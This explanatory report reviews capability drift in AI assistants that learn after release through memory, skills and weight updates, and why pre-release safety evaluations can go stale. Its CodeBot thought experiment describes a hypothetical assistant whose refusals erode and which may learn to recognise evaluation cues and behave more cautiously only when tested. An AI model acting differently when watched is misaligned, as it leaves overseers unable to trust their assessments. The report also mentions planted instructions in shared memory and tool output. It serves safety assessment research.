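# Capability drift in AI systems that keep learning after release

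## How a deployed AI system can keep learning, and what a pre-release assessment covers

Capability drift is change in an AI system after it has been assessed. The system may gain an ability it lacked during the test, lose one it had, or start responding differently to harmful requests. Drift became a practical concern when AI assistants began to carry information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had a memory feature since 2024, and Anthropic's Claude now has one too. Developers and some government institutes test models before release. The results describe the system on the day of the test, and how long they stay accurate depends on what the system does with its experience afterwards.

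### Train, freeze, test, release

An assistant is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Its output depends on its *weights*, numerical parameters that start out random and that training adjusts until the model behaves usefully. The developer freezes the weights when training ends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, written for general readers, explains that praising the model in a chat does not change them.

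Users interact with the model only through a *scaffold*, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and control flow (many papers say "harness"). Many assistants also have a *store*, which is information outside the weights, such as notes about a user, that the system can read in later sessions. A *snapshot* is the whole system at one moment, with its weights, scaffold and stored information fixed.

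In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Oxford researcher Fazl Barez describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The later steps depend on freezing, which is easy to overlook. A safety institute receives model M from the developer, tests it and reports on it, and then the public uses M. The report is informative about public use because the institute tested the same model. It stays valid until the developer ships a new version, which the institute can test in turn.

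Relying on a pre-release test assumes that the tested version behaved acceptably and that people are using that version. When a system learns after release, the second assumption becomes false. This kind of failure is easy to miss because the test report is still accurate about the version it covered.

### The update rule

A *learning system* is a deployed AI system whose later behaviour depends on what it met in earlier use. The procedure that turns experience into a change of weights, scaffold or store is its *update rule*, U. Write w for the weights, s for the store and e for experience (what users typed, what the system answered, what feedback came back). One step of learning is then

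$$(w_{n+1},\, s_{n+1}) = U(w_n,\, s_n,\, e_n)$$

and the assessed snapshot is (w₀, s₀), with the scaffold held constant. In a frozen system U hands back exactly what it received, so step 1,000 is the same as step 0. In a chatbot that takes notes, w never moves and s does. A system that retrains on its conversations moves w. An agent (a system that acts through tools) that rewrites its own scaffold needs a third symbol in the brackets, and the bookkeeping is otherwise unchanged.

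*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, models a system that keeps learning as having a single internal state, which can include earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other system parameters. The system draws each output from a probability distribution that depends on the new input and on that state. Because the state can change, the same question can get a different answer in June than in March, even apart from a language model's ordinary randomness.

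The experience term also depends partly on the system's own behavior. Users react to what the system wrote, and an agent's choice of tool affects which result it gets back. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard learning with this feedback loop as more complex than learning from inputs that don't depend on the system's outputs, and more likely to make forecasts fail.

### Three levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the mechanisms by the object that changes.

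*In-context* learning happens within one session. As earlier turns fill the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once, the model's replies change in response. A user who corrects the units in a calculation may get the right units for the rest of that session but have to repeat the correction in the next. If n in the equation counts sessions, the equation does not capture this kind of learning.

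*Storage-based* learning gives the system a store that it can write to and then read from in later turns or sessions. Examples include chatbot memory, retrieval-augmented generation (the system looks up documents and places them in the context), and *skills* (written procedures, often with code, that an agent can load for a type of task). The weights remain the ones that evaluators tested.

*Parameter-based* learning changes the system's parameters after release in response to experience. The paper includes changes to an agent's architecture as well as its weights, so an agent that rewrites its scaffold can belong to this level even if its weights stay the same. The levels also overlap in other ways (some retrieval systems update their search index during use), and one product can combine all three.

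Barez reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights, because someone can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody yet knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Transformer makes the same distinction and compares a chatbot with memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and checks his notes instead.

That difference in remedy matters, but the wider usage is better for judging whether a test result still holds. An assistant with six months of stored notes may answer differently from the one evaluators tested, and if it does, their report is out of date whichever component changed. The narrow usage would also exclude the memory features that most people have. Usage among researchers seems to have shifted as well. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that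 the field now largely frames continual learning as context management, which means deciding what text to give the model.

The wider usage still excludes cases where a company collects feedback, trains a new version on it and releases that version, or where a customer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) once on private data. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude both cases because neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. Both also leave time to run tests between training and use.

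Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on live users' reactions, which makes the model hard to classify as either a learning system or a series of releases. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle, in which RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from interactions with the current checkpoint, or saved set of weights. It distils them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs its evaluation suites and deploys the new checkpoint if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Each deployed checkpoint is formally a new version that has passed a test, but the post presents the tests as a guard against significant regressions and describes no separate safety assessment. If Cursor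 ran these cycles back to back, an outside evaluator who needed three weeks per model would finish about a hundred checkpoints behind. For assessment purposes, Composer therefore looks more like a learning system than a series of releases.

### What can drift

*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, while *propensity* is what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses a harmful request. A capability test is designed to elicit the system's best performance, and a propensity test measures how often the system behaves a certain way in a given situation. A model may be able to write malware but refuse every time. If it later stops refusing, its capability has not changed, so a capability test alone would not detect the difference.

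*Drift* is any change in a system's capabilities or propensities since the assessed snapshot, whether it gets worse at arithmetic or better at breaking into servers. The system's *trajectory* is the path its capabilities and propensities follow as it accumulates experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues picture the trajectory as a line on a plane, with capability on one axis and propensity on the other, and a conventional evaluation as a single point at the start. They leave out items of factual knowledge, such as a password saved in a memory file, and affordances, meaning the tools and permissions that a deployment supplies, because these matter only in particular situations. An assistant with a stored password and access to a server can do damage that could not be predicted from changes in its general skill.

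Researchers can measure drift by comparing a system with a *stateless baseline*, which is the same system on the same tasks with everything it has learned in use withheld or wiped. If a coding agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with its notes and 52 without them, its *gain* is 8 points. That gain could come from general improvement or from recalling tasks it has already seen, so careful experiments use *held-out tasks*, which the system did not encounter while learning.

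### Copies of one model

Two copies of a released assistant might start with the same weights, the same empty store and the same update rule, one at a hospital's billing office and the other at a firm that tests computer security. Their experience differs from the first day, so by the equation their states can differ after a single step. Strictly speaking, the pre-release assessment covers both copies only at step 0. How much this matters is an empirical question, and it may often matter very little. If each user has a private store, there are as many trajectories as users, and Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that testing every copy after every step is infeasible.

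If both copies instead write to one shared store, they stay alike between sessions, and an assessor has one object to examine instead of two. But a mistaken note from the billing office, or one that an attacker planted there, can then alter the output the security firm gets. The shared store also brings together knowledge that no single user's copy would have gathered. Central retraining pools experience in the same way, as with Composer, where one set of weights is trained on the reactions of many users.

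### Six months of CodeBot

Barez illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators test whether it will generate malware (it refuses and explains why), whether it can help exploit known vulnerabilities (to a limited extent, with warnings) and whether it writes secure code by default (it does, following Open Worldwide Application Security Project guidelines). CodeBot passes, and people start to use it.

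Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons. It learns from these conversations, and its knowledge of exploitation techniques grows. The finding of "limited capability" was correct at release but is now wrong, although nobody meant to teach CodeBot anything dangerous.

In the same months, users push back when CodeBot refuses, saying that they are security professionals who need the code for penetration testing. Many of them are telling the truth. Under an update rule that favours whatever satisfies users, CodeBot will learn that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate. Over thousands of interactions its threshold for refusing shifts, and the malware finding no longer holds either, even though nobody has attacked the system. Barez adds that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so it could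 be erased by catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new.

Testing CodeBot again at month six may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. By then it may have learned to recognize cues that go with evaluations, such as formal phrasing and systematic probing, and to behave more cautiously when they appear. Testing continuously could make this worse, because CodeBot would learn from the tests too.

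The CodeBot scenario is a thought experiment, and some parts are more plausible than others. CodeBot's knowledge of exploits would grow as long as training on a subject teaches the subject. The shift in its refusals depends on an update rule that rewards user satisfaction. To learn to detect evaluations, the system would have to encounter enough tests to distinguish them from ordinary use, and something in its feedback would have to favour caution during tests but not elsewhere. Barez introduces that last possibility with a "perhaps".

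The same scenario could partly occur if the system saved what it learned in a memory store instead of updating its weights. A file of notes on exploits would increase its capability, and a saved line identifying the user as a security professional might make it refuse less often. The difference is that somebody could find and delete that line.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

In the big general assistants, only the memory store changes between versions. In-context learning has been widespread for years, while storage-based learning reached the mass market in stages, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes for ChatGPT. Saved memories arrived in April 2024. The system wrote them during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that compiles a memory from past chats without being asked.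 A more capable version began to reach paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026 (iClarified, *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT*, 2026), with free users due to follow within weeks. OpenAI puts the scale at hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources memory can draw on, depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary, but it may not include everything memory can use, so an outside assessor who saw only the summary might not see the whole store. Temporary chats stay closer to the tested snapshot because they neither create nor update memories, as do ChatGPT's healthcare and regulated workspaces, where the newest form of memory is off by default. Separately from memory, OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models if the user's settings allow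 it, which is the ordinary route to a new version.

Anthropic gave all Claude users, free and paid, persistent memory in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's guide for its staff and students. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a redesign in which the memory updates during a conversation instead of after it, and the chat product shares one memory with Cowork, a product that carries out tasks for the user. This memory is on by default for individual plans. In company plans, administrators control it, and it stays off until the individual user turns it on.

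According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with an empty context and loads two kinds of file. People write the first kind, instruction files, and Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. A team can share these files through its code repository, and an organisation can install one for everyone. Claude writes the second kind, called "auto memory", from corrections and preferences. These notes belong to one working copy of a project, and each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them. Skills load only when the user invokes them or Claude judges them relevant to the request. Auto memory is storage-based learning in the full sense, while an instruction file or skill written by a person is closer to configuration. Developers who build their own agents on Claude can get something similar from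 a memory tool, which Anthropic had in beta testing by late 2025. The tool gives Claude a directory of files that it checks before starting a task and can edit as it works.

Parameter-based learning is still mostly confined to research. Barez judged in January 2026 that it had not arrived at scale for frontier models, and the memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic have shipped since add to the memory store rather than changing the model's parameters. Composer is one commercial exception. Inc. Russia reports that another comes from a start-up called Trajectory, whose platform retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's own applications, and that its clients include Harvey, which uses it for contract analysis. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment, described in a preprint of 16 November, in which a model with 27 billion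 weights edited some of them itself and gained at most 6.6 percentage points on held-out mathematics problems. The newspaper found no independent replication. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions.

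## What agents gain from remembering past work

In most products, the agent's stored notes are the part that changes, so an old assessment is misleading mainly to the extent that the agent works better with its notes than without them. Researchers have measured that difference in web-browsing agents since 2024, and more recently in current models that query databases, serve bank customers and forecast sales. The results range from large improvements to worse performance, and much depends on how closely the later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

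### The memory cycle

Suppose an agent answers staff questions about a shop's database. Asked for the average price of the electronics, it runs a query and answers $4,900 (it *acts*). The manager replies that the figure is a hundred times too high (*feedback*). The scaffold then gives the language model the record of the session and the manager's reply, and prompts it to work out what went wrong (*reflection*). The electronics table lists prices in cents while the other tables use dollars, and the agent *writes* one line about this to its store.

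A week later another employee asks which headphones cost less than $50. The scaffold searches the memory store for entries that resemble the question, finds the note about cents and adds it to the context (*retrieval*), so the agent gets the query right the first time. The last step is *pruning*, which means removing entries that are no longer correct. If the shop moves to a new database with every price in dollars, the note about cents will cause wrong answers until a person or program removes it.

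Any of these steps can go wrong. Users rarely explain their complaints as clearly as this manager did, so many designs use a language model to judge whether a run succeeded, and the judge makes mistakes. Reflection can identify the wrong cause. Retrieval gets harder as the store grows. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes "functional forgetting", in which a note still exists but ranks so low in the search that the agent never sees it. The paper proposes checking, in order, whether the system kept the lesson, can find it, uses it, and gets a better result by using it. Many memory benchmarks only test whether an agent can recall facts from its history, which provides little evidence about the last two checks.

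### Workflows from successes, strategies from failures

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and much-copied design. Its agent browses websites and stores *workflows*, which are routines that recur across tasks. Each workflow has a short description of its purpose and a list of steps. Each step records what the page looks like, the reasoning behind the next move, and the action as a line of code. When the agent extracts a workflow from a finished task, it is instructed to split the task into smaller pieces and replace specifics with placeholders. For example, a task about buying dry cat food on Amazon yields a routine for finding "{product-name}" on Amazon.

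The agent can learn offline from supplied worked examples, or online from its own attempts. When it learns online, a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and only those judged successful become workflows for later tasks. Workflows can build on each other. On a map site, for example, the agent learned to find a place by its name, then used that workflow as the first part of a longer one for finding a zip code.

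Wang and colleagues tested the online version with GPT-4 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, and it solved 35.5% of them. The best published agent without site-specific human help had solved 23.5%, but that agent also read the pages' HTML code. It solved 15.0% when the researchers gave it the same simplified view of the pages that their own agent used, so that run is the closer match to a stateless baseline. On the map site, the online version made most of its improvement within about the first 40 tasks.

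WebArena generates many of its tasks from templates, so one good workflow might solve every task built from the same template. To check this, the team kept one task per template and ran the test again. The agent solved 33.2% of these tasks with memory and 20.5% without it, so most of the gain remained. The tasks still shared websites, though, and the agent kept a separate memory for each site.

Workflows can also do harm. The judge sometimes passes a failed run, and the agent then stores a routine that doesn't work. Even a correct routine can cause errors if the agent follows it too closely. When the researchers let the agent run a whole workflow as a single command, a flight-booking routine typed "New York" and continued without choosing from the list of airports the site had opened.

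A more basic limit is that the design learns nothing from failures, as *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this in *ReasoningBank*. Their agent stores advice instead of routines. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a paragraph of content. Before a task, the scaffold compares the request with earlier ones by *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists) and adds the advice from the closest matches to the agent's instructions. Afterwards, a language model labels the run a success or a failure, and the system draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures. It adds these to the store and never prunes, a simplification the researchers chose to test the core idea by itself.

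The judge's verdict matched the true outcome only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks where the team checked it. This seems to matter less than one would expect, because the agent's success rate hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. Learning from failures helped the agent, which solved 46.5% of the same tasks with memories of successes alone and 49.7% with memories of both successes and failures.

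On WebArena, excluding its map tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also raised the two Gemini models' success rates at fixing bugs in real software, by 4.6 and 3.4 percentage points. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory on the same WebArena tasks. It raised the success rate by 3.6 points with Flash and 0.9 points with Pro, but lowered it by 0.9 points with Claude. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, it had raised the rate by about 20 points. The two experiments differ in more than the model, so the contrast proves little by itself. One possible explanation is that newer models can already search a shop or look up an order, so a stored routine for these tasks doesn't help them.

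### Isolating the gain

An agent's gain from memory can be measured by subtracting the score of the stateless baseline, which is the same system run without memory. The agent's score alone isn't enough, because it may rise over a sequence of tasks only because the later ones are easier, and a strong model may score well without any memory. The subtraction corrects for both, since whatever makes a task easy or hard for that system affects both runs equally.

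Subtraction leaves a problem of scale when the tasks differ. Five points may be a lot for a system that already scores 90 out of 100 and little for one that scores 10. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the gain by the room the system had left to improve, a measure with a precedent in education research:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{stateful} - \text{stateless}}{\text{maximum} - \text{stateless}}$$

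If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, on tasks where the maximum is 1.0, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. Its normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, meaning that memory closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If the system had started at 0.70, the same 0.15 would have closed half the gap. A drop in score gives a negative normalized gain, such as −0.10 for a drop from 0.40 to 0.34.

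Normalized gain doesn't measure how good a system is, because a weak agent that learns a lot can still finish behind a strong one that learns nothing. Any error in the baseline also affects normalized gain, since the baseline appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

### Keeping everything beats taking notes, mostly

Continual Learning Bench appeared in June 2026 and covers six domains. In each one, the agent works through a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure, which is either invented or too obscure for a model to know from training. Experts checked that someone who remembered earlier problems would do better.

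In the database domain, the agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for one product group and dollars for the others. The agent earns more reward if it needs fewer exploratory queries. After question 20 the database changes format, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false. In the radio domain, it gets 90 scans of a frequency band and must map all the transmitters, including those that are silent in the current scan. The software domain consists of 19 bugs from two code repositories. The other three domains involve estimating survival for a fictional disease from five biased studies, forecasting sales for a furniture chain, and playing 120 hands of poker against opponents who follow fixed rules.

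Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of remembering. The simplest keeps the entire history in the context, with no store at all. A "notepad" agent writes and revises its own notes. Mem0, a memory product, extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while a research system called ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after every problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, ran as one long conversation and compressed older material as it grew. Each system went through each domain five times, except Codex, which had fewer runs for lack of resources. Most of the combinations used GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6:

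| Way of remembering | Model | Normalized gain (%) | Cost of a full run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
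| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |

The best result, 25.4%, came from simply keeping the history. The researchers conclude that this method outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is true of ACE and of the notepad with these two models, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than the full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro (9.4% against 6.2%). The margins of error overlap in several of these comparisons. They also exclude variation between baseline runs, because the team ran each stateless baseline only once. An unlucky baseline run would make a system look like a better learner than it is.

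The gains behind the 25.4% average were also uneven. Applying the same formula to each domain's published totals gives the winning system a normalized gain of about 71% in sales forecasting, 25% in the database, 24% in radio monitoring, 23% in software, 7% in the disease studies and 3% in poker. Sales forecasting thus accounts for almost half of the average. In that domain, the furniture chain deletes its older sales data every year. An agent with memory can fit its forecast to several years and several stores, while the stateless version has one store's figures for one year, so some of the measured learning comes just from having kept the data.

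Memory also made some systems worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard bet) over the 120 poker hands when it treated each hand as new, but about 115 when it kept a notepad. The opponents change during the game, and advice for playing against someone who calls every bet loses chips against someone who only plays strong hands. Outdated advice may explain the drop, although the researchers don't trace the cause in this case. More generally, they blame stale beliefs and false generalizations. In one sales run, an agent decided from a single round of feedback that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales for five years. Its next score was slightly lower, so it forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same bed frame.

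Other failures involved information that an agent had but didn't use. By the fifteenth disease study, one agent had already seen the variables it needed, but it dismissed them as belonging to a different database and submitted the same survival figures for 28 groups of patients. To see how common this was, Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts: the gain on the first problem after a change of conditions, when only older knowledge could help, and the gain on the problems that followed. For GPT-5.4 with the full history, nearly all the gain came on the later problems, so the system adapted to each new situation but carried over little from the previous one.

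The full history may do so well because writing a note means deciding what will matter before the next question arrives, while a model that keeps everything can put off that decision. Keeping everything takes a lot of computation, which is feasible for sequences this short, but an assistant that someone has used every day for a year has a far longer history. It is also only in-context learning, so the agent returns to its snapshot when the conversation closes. Assessors therefore have more reason to worry about the more persistent kinds of memory, most of which changed performance less than the full history did on this benchmark.

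### The same 97 tasks, four times over

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) reports more striking figures. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They have released their test software and data, so others can check the result, but nobody independent of the company chose the tasks or the comparison.

The study uses the banking section of τ-bench, a set of 97 tasks in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. The agent can look up and change account records, and a task counts as solved if the database ends up in exactly the right state. The agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. This is hard for models, and the best published success rates are around 25%.

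The experiment compared three conditions. The baseline agent searches the policy documents and remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. The "experience" agent also has a memory store, and after each conversation it learns only whether it succeeded. After a failure it may only write down what to avoid, because it doesn't know what would have worked. When the "instruction" agent fails, it receives the verified list of correct actions and a comparison with what it did, and it writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". Spark manages the stored notes by merging duplicates, reconciling conflicts and pruning old notes.

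Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times. Mistral Large, a model with openly available weights, succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts in the baseline condition, 10.3% with experience and 17.0% with instruction. The study's headline figures of 1.6 and 2.6 times the baseline come from these results. The baseline agent never solved 84 of the tasks in four attempts. The agent with instruction solved 22 of those at least once, and the agent with experience solved 5.

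With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, instruction raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%, again 1.6 times the baseline. Multiples like these favour the model that starts lower. Normalized gain, the share of the distance to a perfect score that instruction closed, was about 11% for Mistral Large and about 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. By this measure the stronger model gained more from its memory, even though its multiple is smaller. Both figures are below the best average in Continual Learning Bench.

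Some of the instruction agent's improvement may come from looking up answers rather than learning, because it met the same tasks again after failing them and receiving the solutions. Tablan and colleagues argue that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time and that the agent still has to recognize that a stored rule applies. With Mistral Large, the instruction agent solved a task again on the next pass only 65% of the time, so having a rule in the store did not guarantee that the agent would use it well.

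But the first pass suggests fairly clearly that lessons from one banking task helped little, if at all, with others. The agents went through all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the last tasks of that pass the store already held lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had carried over, the agents with memory should have done better than the one without. But Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with instruction, 5 with experience and 6 with no memory, differences that chance could explain. By the fourth pass the instruction agent solved 23, so almost all of the improvement came from repeating the same tasks. The researchers suggest that lessons didn't carry over because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. That's plausible, and it means we can't tell from this study whether Spark would help with new kinds of task.

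Repeating tasks is reasonable in itself, because real bank customers ask the same things repeatedly and companies often correct their agents after a mistake. A pre-release evaluator who gave Mistral Large these tasks once would have reported a success rate of about 6%. After three rounds of corrections, the same model, with unchanged weights, solved 24%. However, the agents in the study always received corrections, and these were always accurate, which no employer can guarantee. Each condition also ran only once.

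In a second experiment, the researchers froze the two stores of notes and swapped them. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with the notes that Mistral Large, the weaker model, had written. Mistral Large improved from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, which was better than it did with its own notes and better than Claude Sonnet 5 did without any. The tasks were again the same 97, so the swap shows that one model can use another's notes, but not whether the notes help with new tasks. The result still matters for assessment because nobody trained Mistral Large or changed its software. Giving it different text files was enough to raise its score above Claude Sonnet 5's score without notes, which had been nearly four times its own.

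### When a second attempt looks like learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is a benchmark of 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, written by more than 50 experts. Each task is a series of five assignments, and the agent must pass each one to unlock the next. In one task, the agent reviews an upgrade to a chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts and tests the fixes, prepares a security sign-off and writes a notice to customers about known defects. Later assignments draw on earlier findings.

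The exam tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold, all with fixed weights and stores that carried over from task to task. Each combination took the whole exam twice. In the first run, it had one attempt at each assignment and got no explanation if it failed. In the second, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work and resubmit. The median improvement from the first run to the second was 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of assignments in the first run and 47.7% in the second.

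The two runs differed in the feedback and the extra attempt, but both had a working memory store, so the 5.3 points don't measure the gain from memory. Measuring that would have required one run with an empty store. Feedback and an extra attempt help even if an agent remembers nothing afterwards. The ladder magnifies their effect, because passing an assignment on the extra attempt unlocks others that would otherwise have counted as failures. Part of the 5.3 points may come from lessons that agents saved after reading the feedback and used later, but the design can't separate that part from the rest.

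*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and describes the stateless baseline that would settle it, which keeps the model, tasks, feedback and budget the same but resets the agent's memory before every task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends much the same control. Until somebody runs it, the exam shows only how well agents handle long professional assignments and how much they benefit from being told what they got wrong. The run-to-run noise is also hard to judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a scaffold called OpenClaw, did slightly worse with two attempts than with one (10.0% against 11.3%). That could be chance, or the agent may have learned bad lessons from the feedback.

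The scaffold makes a large difference. Six models took the exam in both OpenClaw and a rival scaffold, Hermes-Agent. With two attempts, they averaged 16.8% in OpenClaw and 28.2% in Hermes-Agent. The scaffolds differ in how they plan, call tools and manage context as well as in how they keep memories, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

### General skill or local knowledge

An agent that improves after a month in one company may have become better at its kind of work in general, or may have learned where that company keeps things. The difference matters to an assessor because general improvement would make the pre-release results less reliable everywhere, while local knowledge would do so mainly at that company.

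Most of the measured gains seem limited to the tasks that produced them. The lessons in the bank study helped with the task they came from and had no visible effect on the others. Continual Learning Bench deliberately uses structure that no model could know in advance, such as a shop's column names or a transmitter's position, so an agent that has learned all of it is no better at databases or radio in general. The sales result, the largest of the six, depends partly on old data that the stateless version never receives.

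The evidence that agents learn something more general comes from the two web-browsing designs, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory. Some of ReasoningBank's advice would be useful on any website, such as checking an identifier again before relying on it. Ouyang and colleagues found improvements on tasks that involve several websites, but this part of the test is so small that the improvement comes to one or two extra tasks for each model. Wang and colleagues came closer to a proper test on held-out tasks by giving their agent workflows from unrelated kinds of website. It chose the right next step 32.6% of the time, compared with 18.6% for an agent without workflows, but it completed whole tasks no more often (0.7% against 1.0%). The agent in the comparison was also a different system, not the same one with its memory removed. When Ouyang's team repeated the cross-domain test with newer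 models and let the agent learn as it went, Agent Workflow Memory made it slightly worse at choosing steps.

A direct test would let an agent work in one company until its memory store is full, remove everything specific to that company, and measure how much the remaining memory helps it do the same kind of work elsewhere. None of these studies did that. On present evidence, the general gain from this kind of memory is probably a few percentage points with current models, and it could be zero.

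That is moderately reassuring about pre-release tests of general ability, provided the tested abilities don't depend much on local facts. Some do, such as an agent's ability to damage a company's network, which depends partly on knowing the company's servers and passwords. The agent learns these only after release.

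## What agents gain from libraries of written skills

Skills are easier to share than notes from past work, which usually stay with the agent that wrote them. Each skill is a self-contained procedure that any compatible agent can load, and about two million were public by the spring of 2026. Good skills raise an agent's success rate about as much as the best memory systems do. How an agent can produce good skills itself is less clear. Instructions that a model writes before trying a task have mostly been useless or harmful, but instructions drawn from runs that passed a check have helped.

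### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run and documents for it to consult. Most skills are small. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) downloaded about 767,000 public skills and found that 60% consist of only SKILL.md, with a median length of roughly 1,200 tokens.

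*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example of a skill for a simulated household. Its description is "Cool the requested item and put it in the requested receptacle." The eight steps are to go to the item, pick it up, go to the cooling appliance, open it, cool the item, go to the receptacle, put the item there and report that the task is complete. Other lines cover when to use the skill and when to stop.

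At first the agent sees only each skill's name and description. It opens the full file if the description seems to fit the task, an arrangement called progressive disclosure. This saves space, but a long list of descriptions still takes up a lot of it. In one of Chalef and colleagues' tests, a list of 62 skills added about 2,300 tokens to every call to the model, or 37 tokens per skill. At that rate a list of 34,000 skills would take well over a million tokens, so an agent with access to a large collection has to search it. Whether the agent reads the whole list or searches it, it may never open a useful skill that has a vague description.

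The idea of a skill library goes back to Voyager (2023), an agent that explored the game Minecraft. It wrote small programs, improved them using feedback from running them, and kept the ones that worked.

Later designs store procedures as text, so they suit work that can't be written as a program. Anthropic published its skill format as an open standard in December 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026. OpenAI's Codex can load the same skill folders as Claude Code. Li and colleagues counted 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and 2,014,000 in the spring. Part of that growth may come from a wider search, and a skill published in two places can be counted twice.

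### How a library grows

People write many skills by hand, but software can also compile them from an agent's runs, which makes the library a store with its own update rule. Zep AI, where Chalef and colleagues work, sells a service of this kind.

The scaffold records each attempt as a list of events with an outcome. A success can support a new skill only if something other than the agent confirmed it, such as a test suite or an authorised person. A language model acting as the Reflector then proposes a change to the library. It might draft a new skill, edit one part of an old one or merge two that overlap. It also replaces names and account numbers with placeholders. A model acting as the Curator checks every claim in the proposal against the recorded events. Scanners reject drafts that contain personal data or instructions planted in a tool's output. By default, proposals that pass these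 checks enter the library without human review.

Later uses affect how high a skill ranks in searches. Zep multiplies its text-match score by a weight:

$$w = \frac{k \cdot \frac{n}{n+1} + s}{k + t}$$

Here n is the number of separate successes behind the skill (a retry and the original attempt count as one), t is the number of later uses with a confirmed outcome, and s is how many of those succeeded. The constant k sets how much weight the original evidence gets. A skill compiled from one success starts with a weight of 0.5. If k is 4, four successful uses would raise it to (2 + 4) / 8 = 0.75, and four failures would lower it to 2 / 8 = 0.25. A bad skill therefore ranks lower in the results, though it may stay in the library for some time. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the weight records only an association, since an agent may succeed after reading a skill that didn't help.

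Merging skills is risky. In the tests, two versions of a task needed opposite rules. One concerned songs the user had "liked and downloaded", and the other concerned songs the user had "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept one rule for both. On that group of tasks, two of the tested combinations of model and reasoning effort did worse with skills than without them.

### Curated skills against self-written ones

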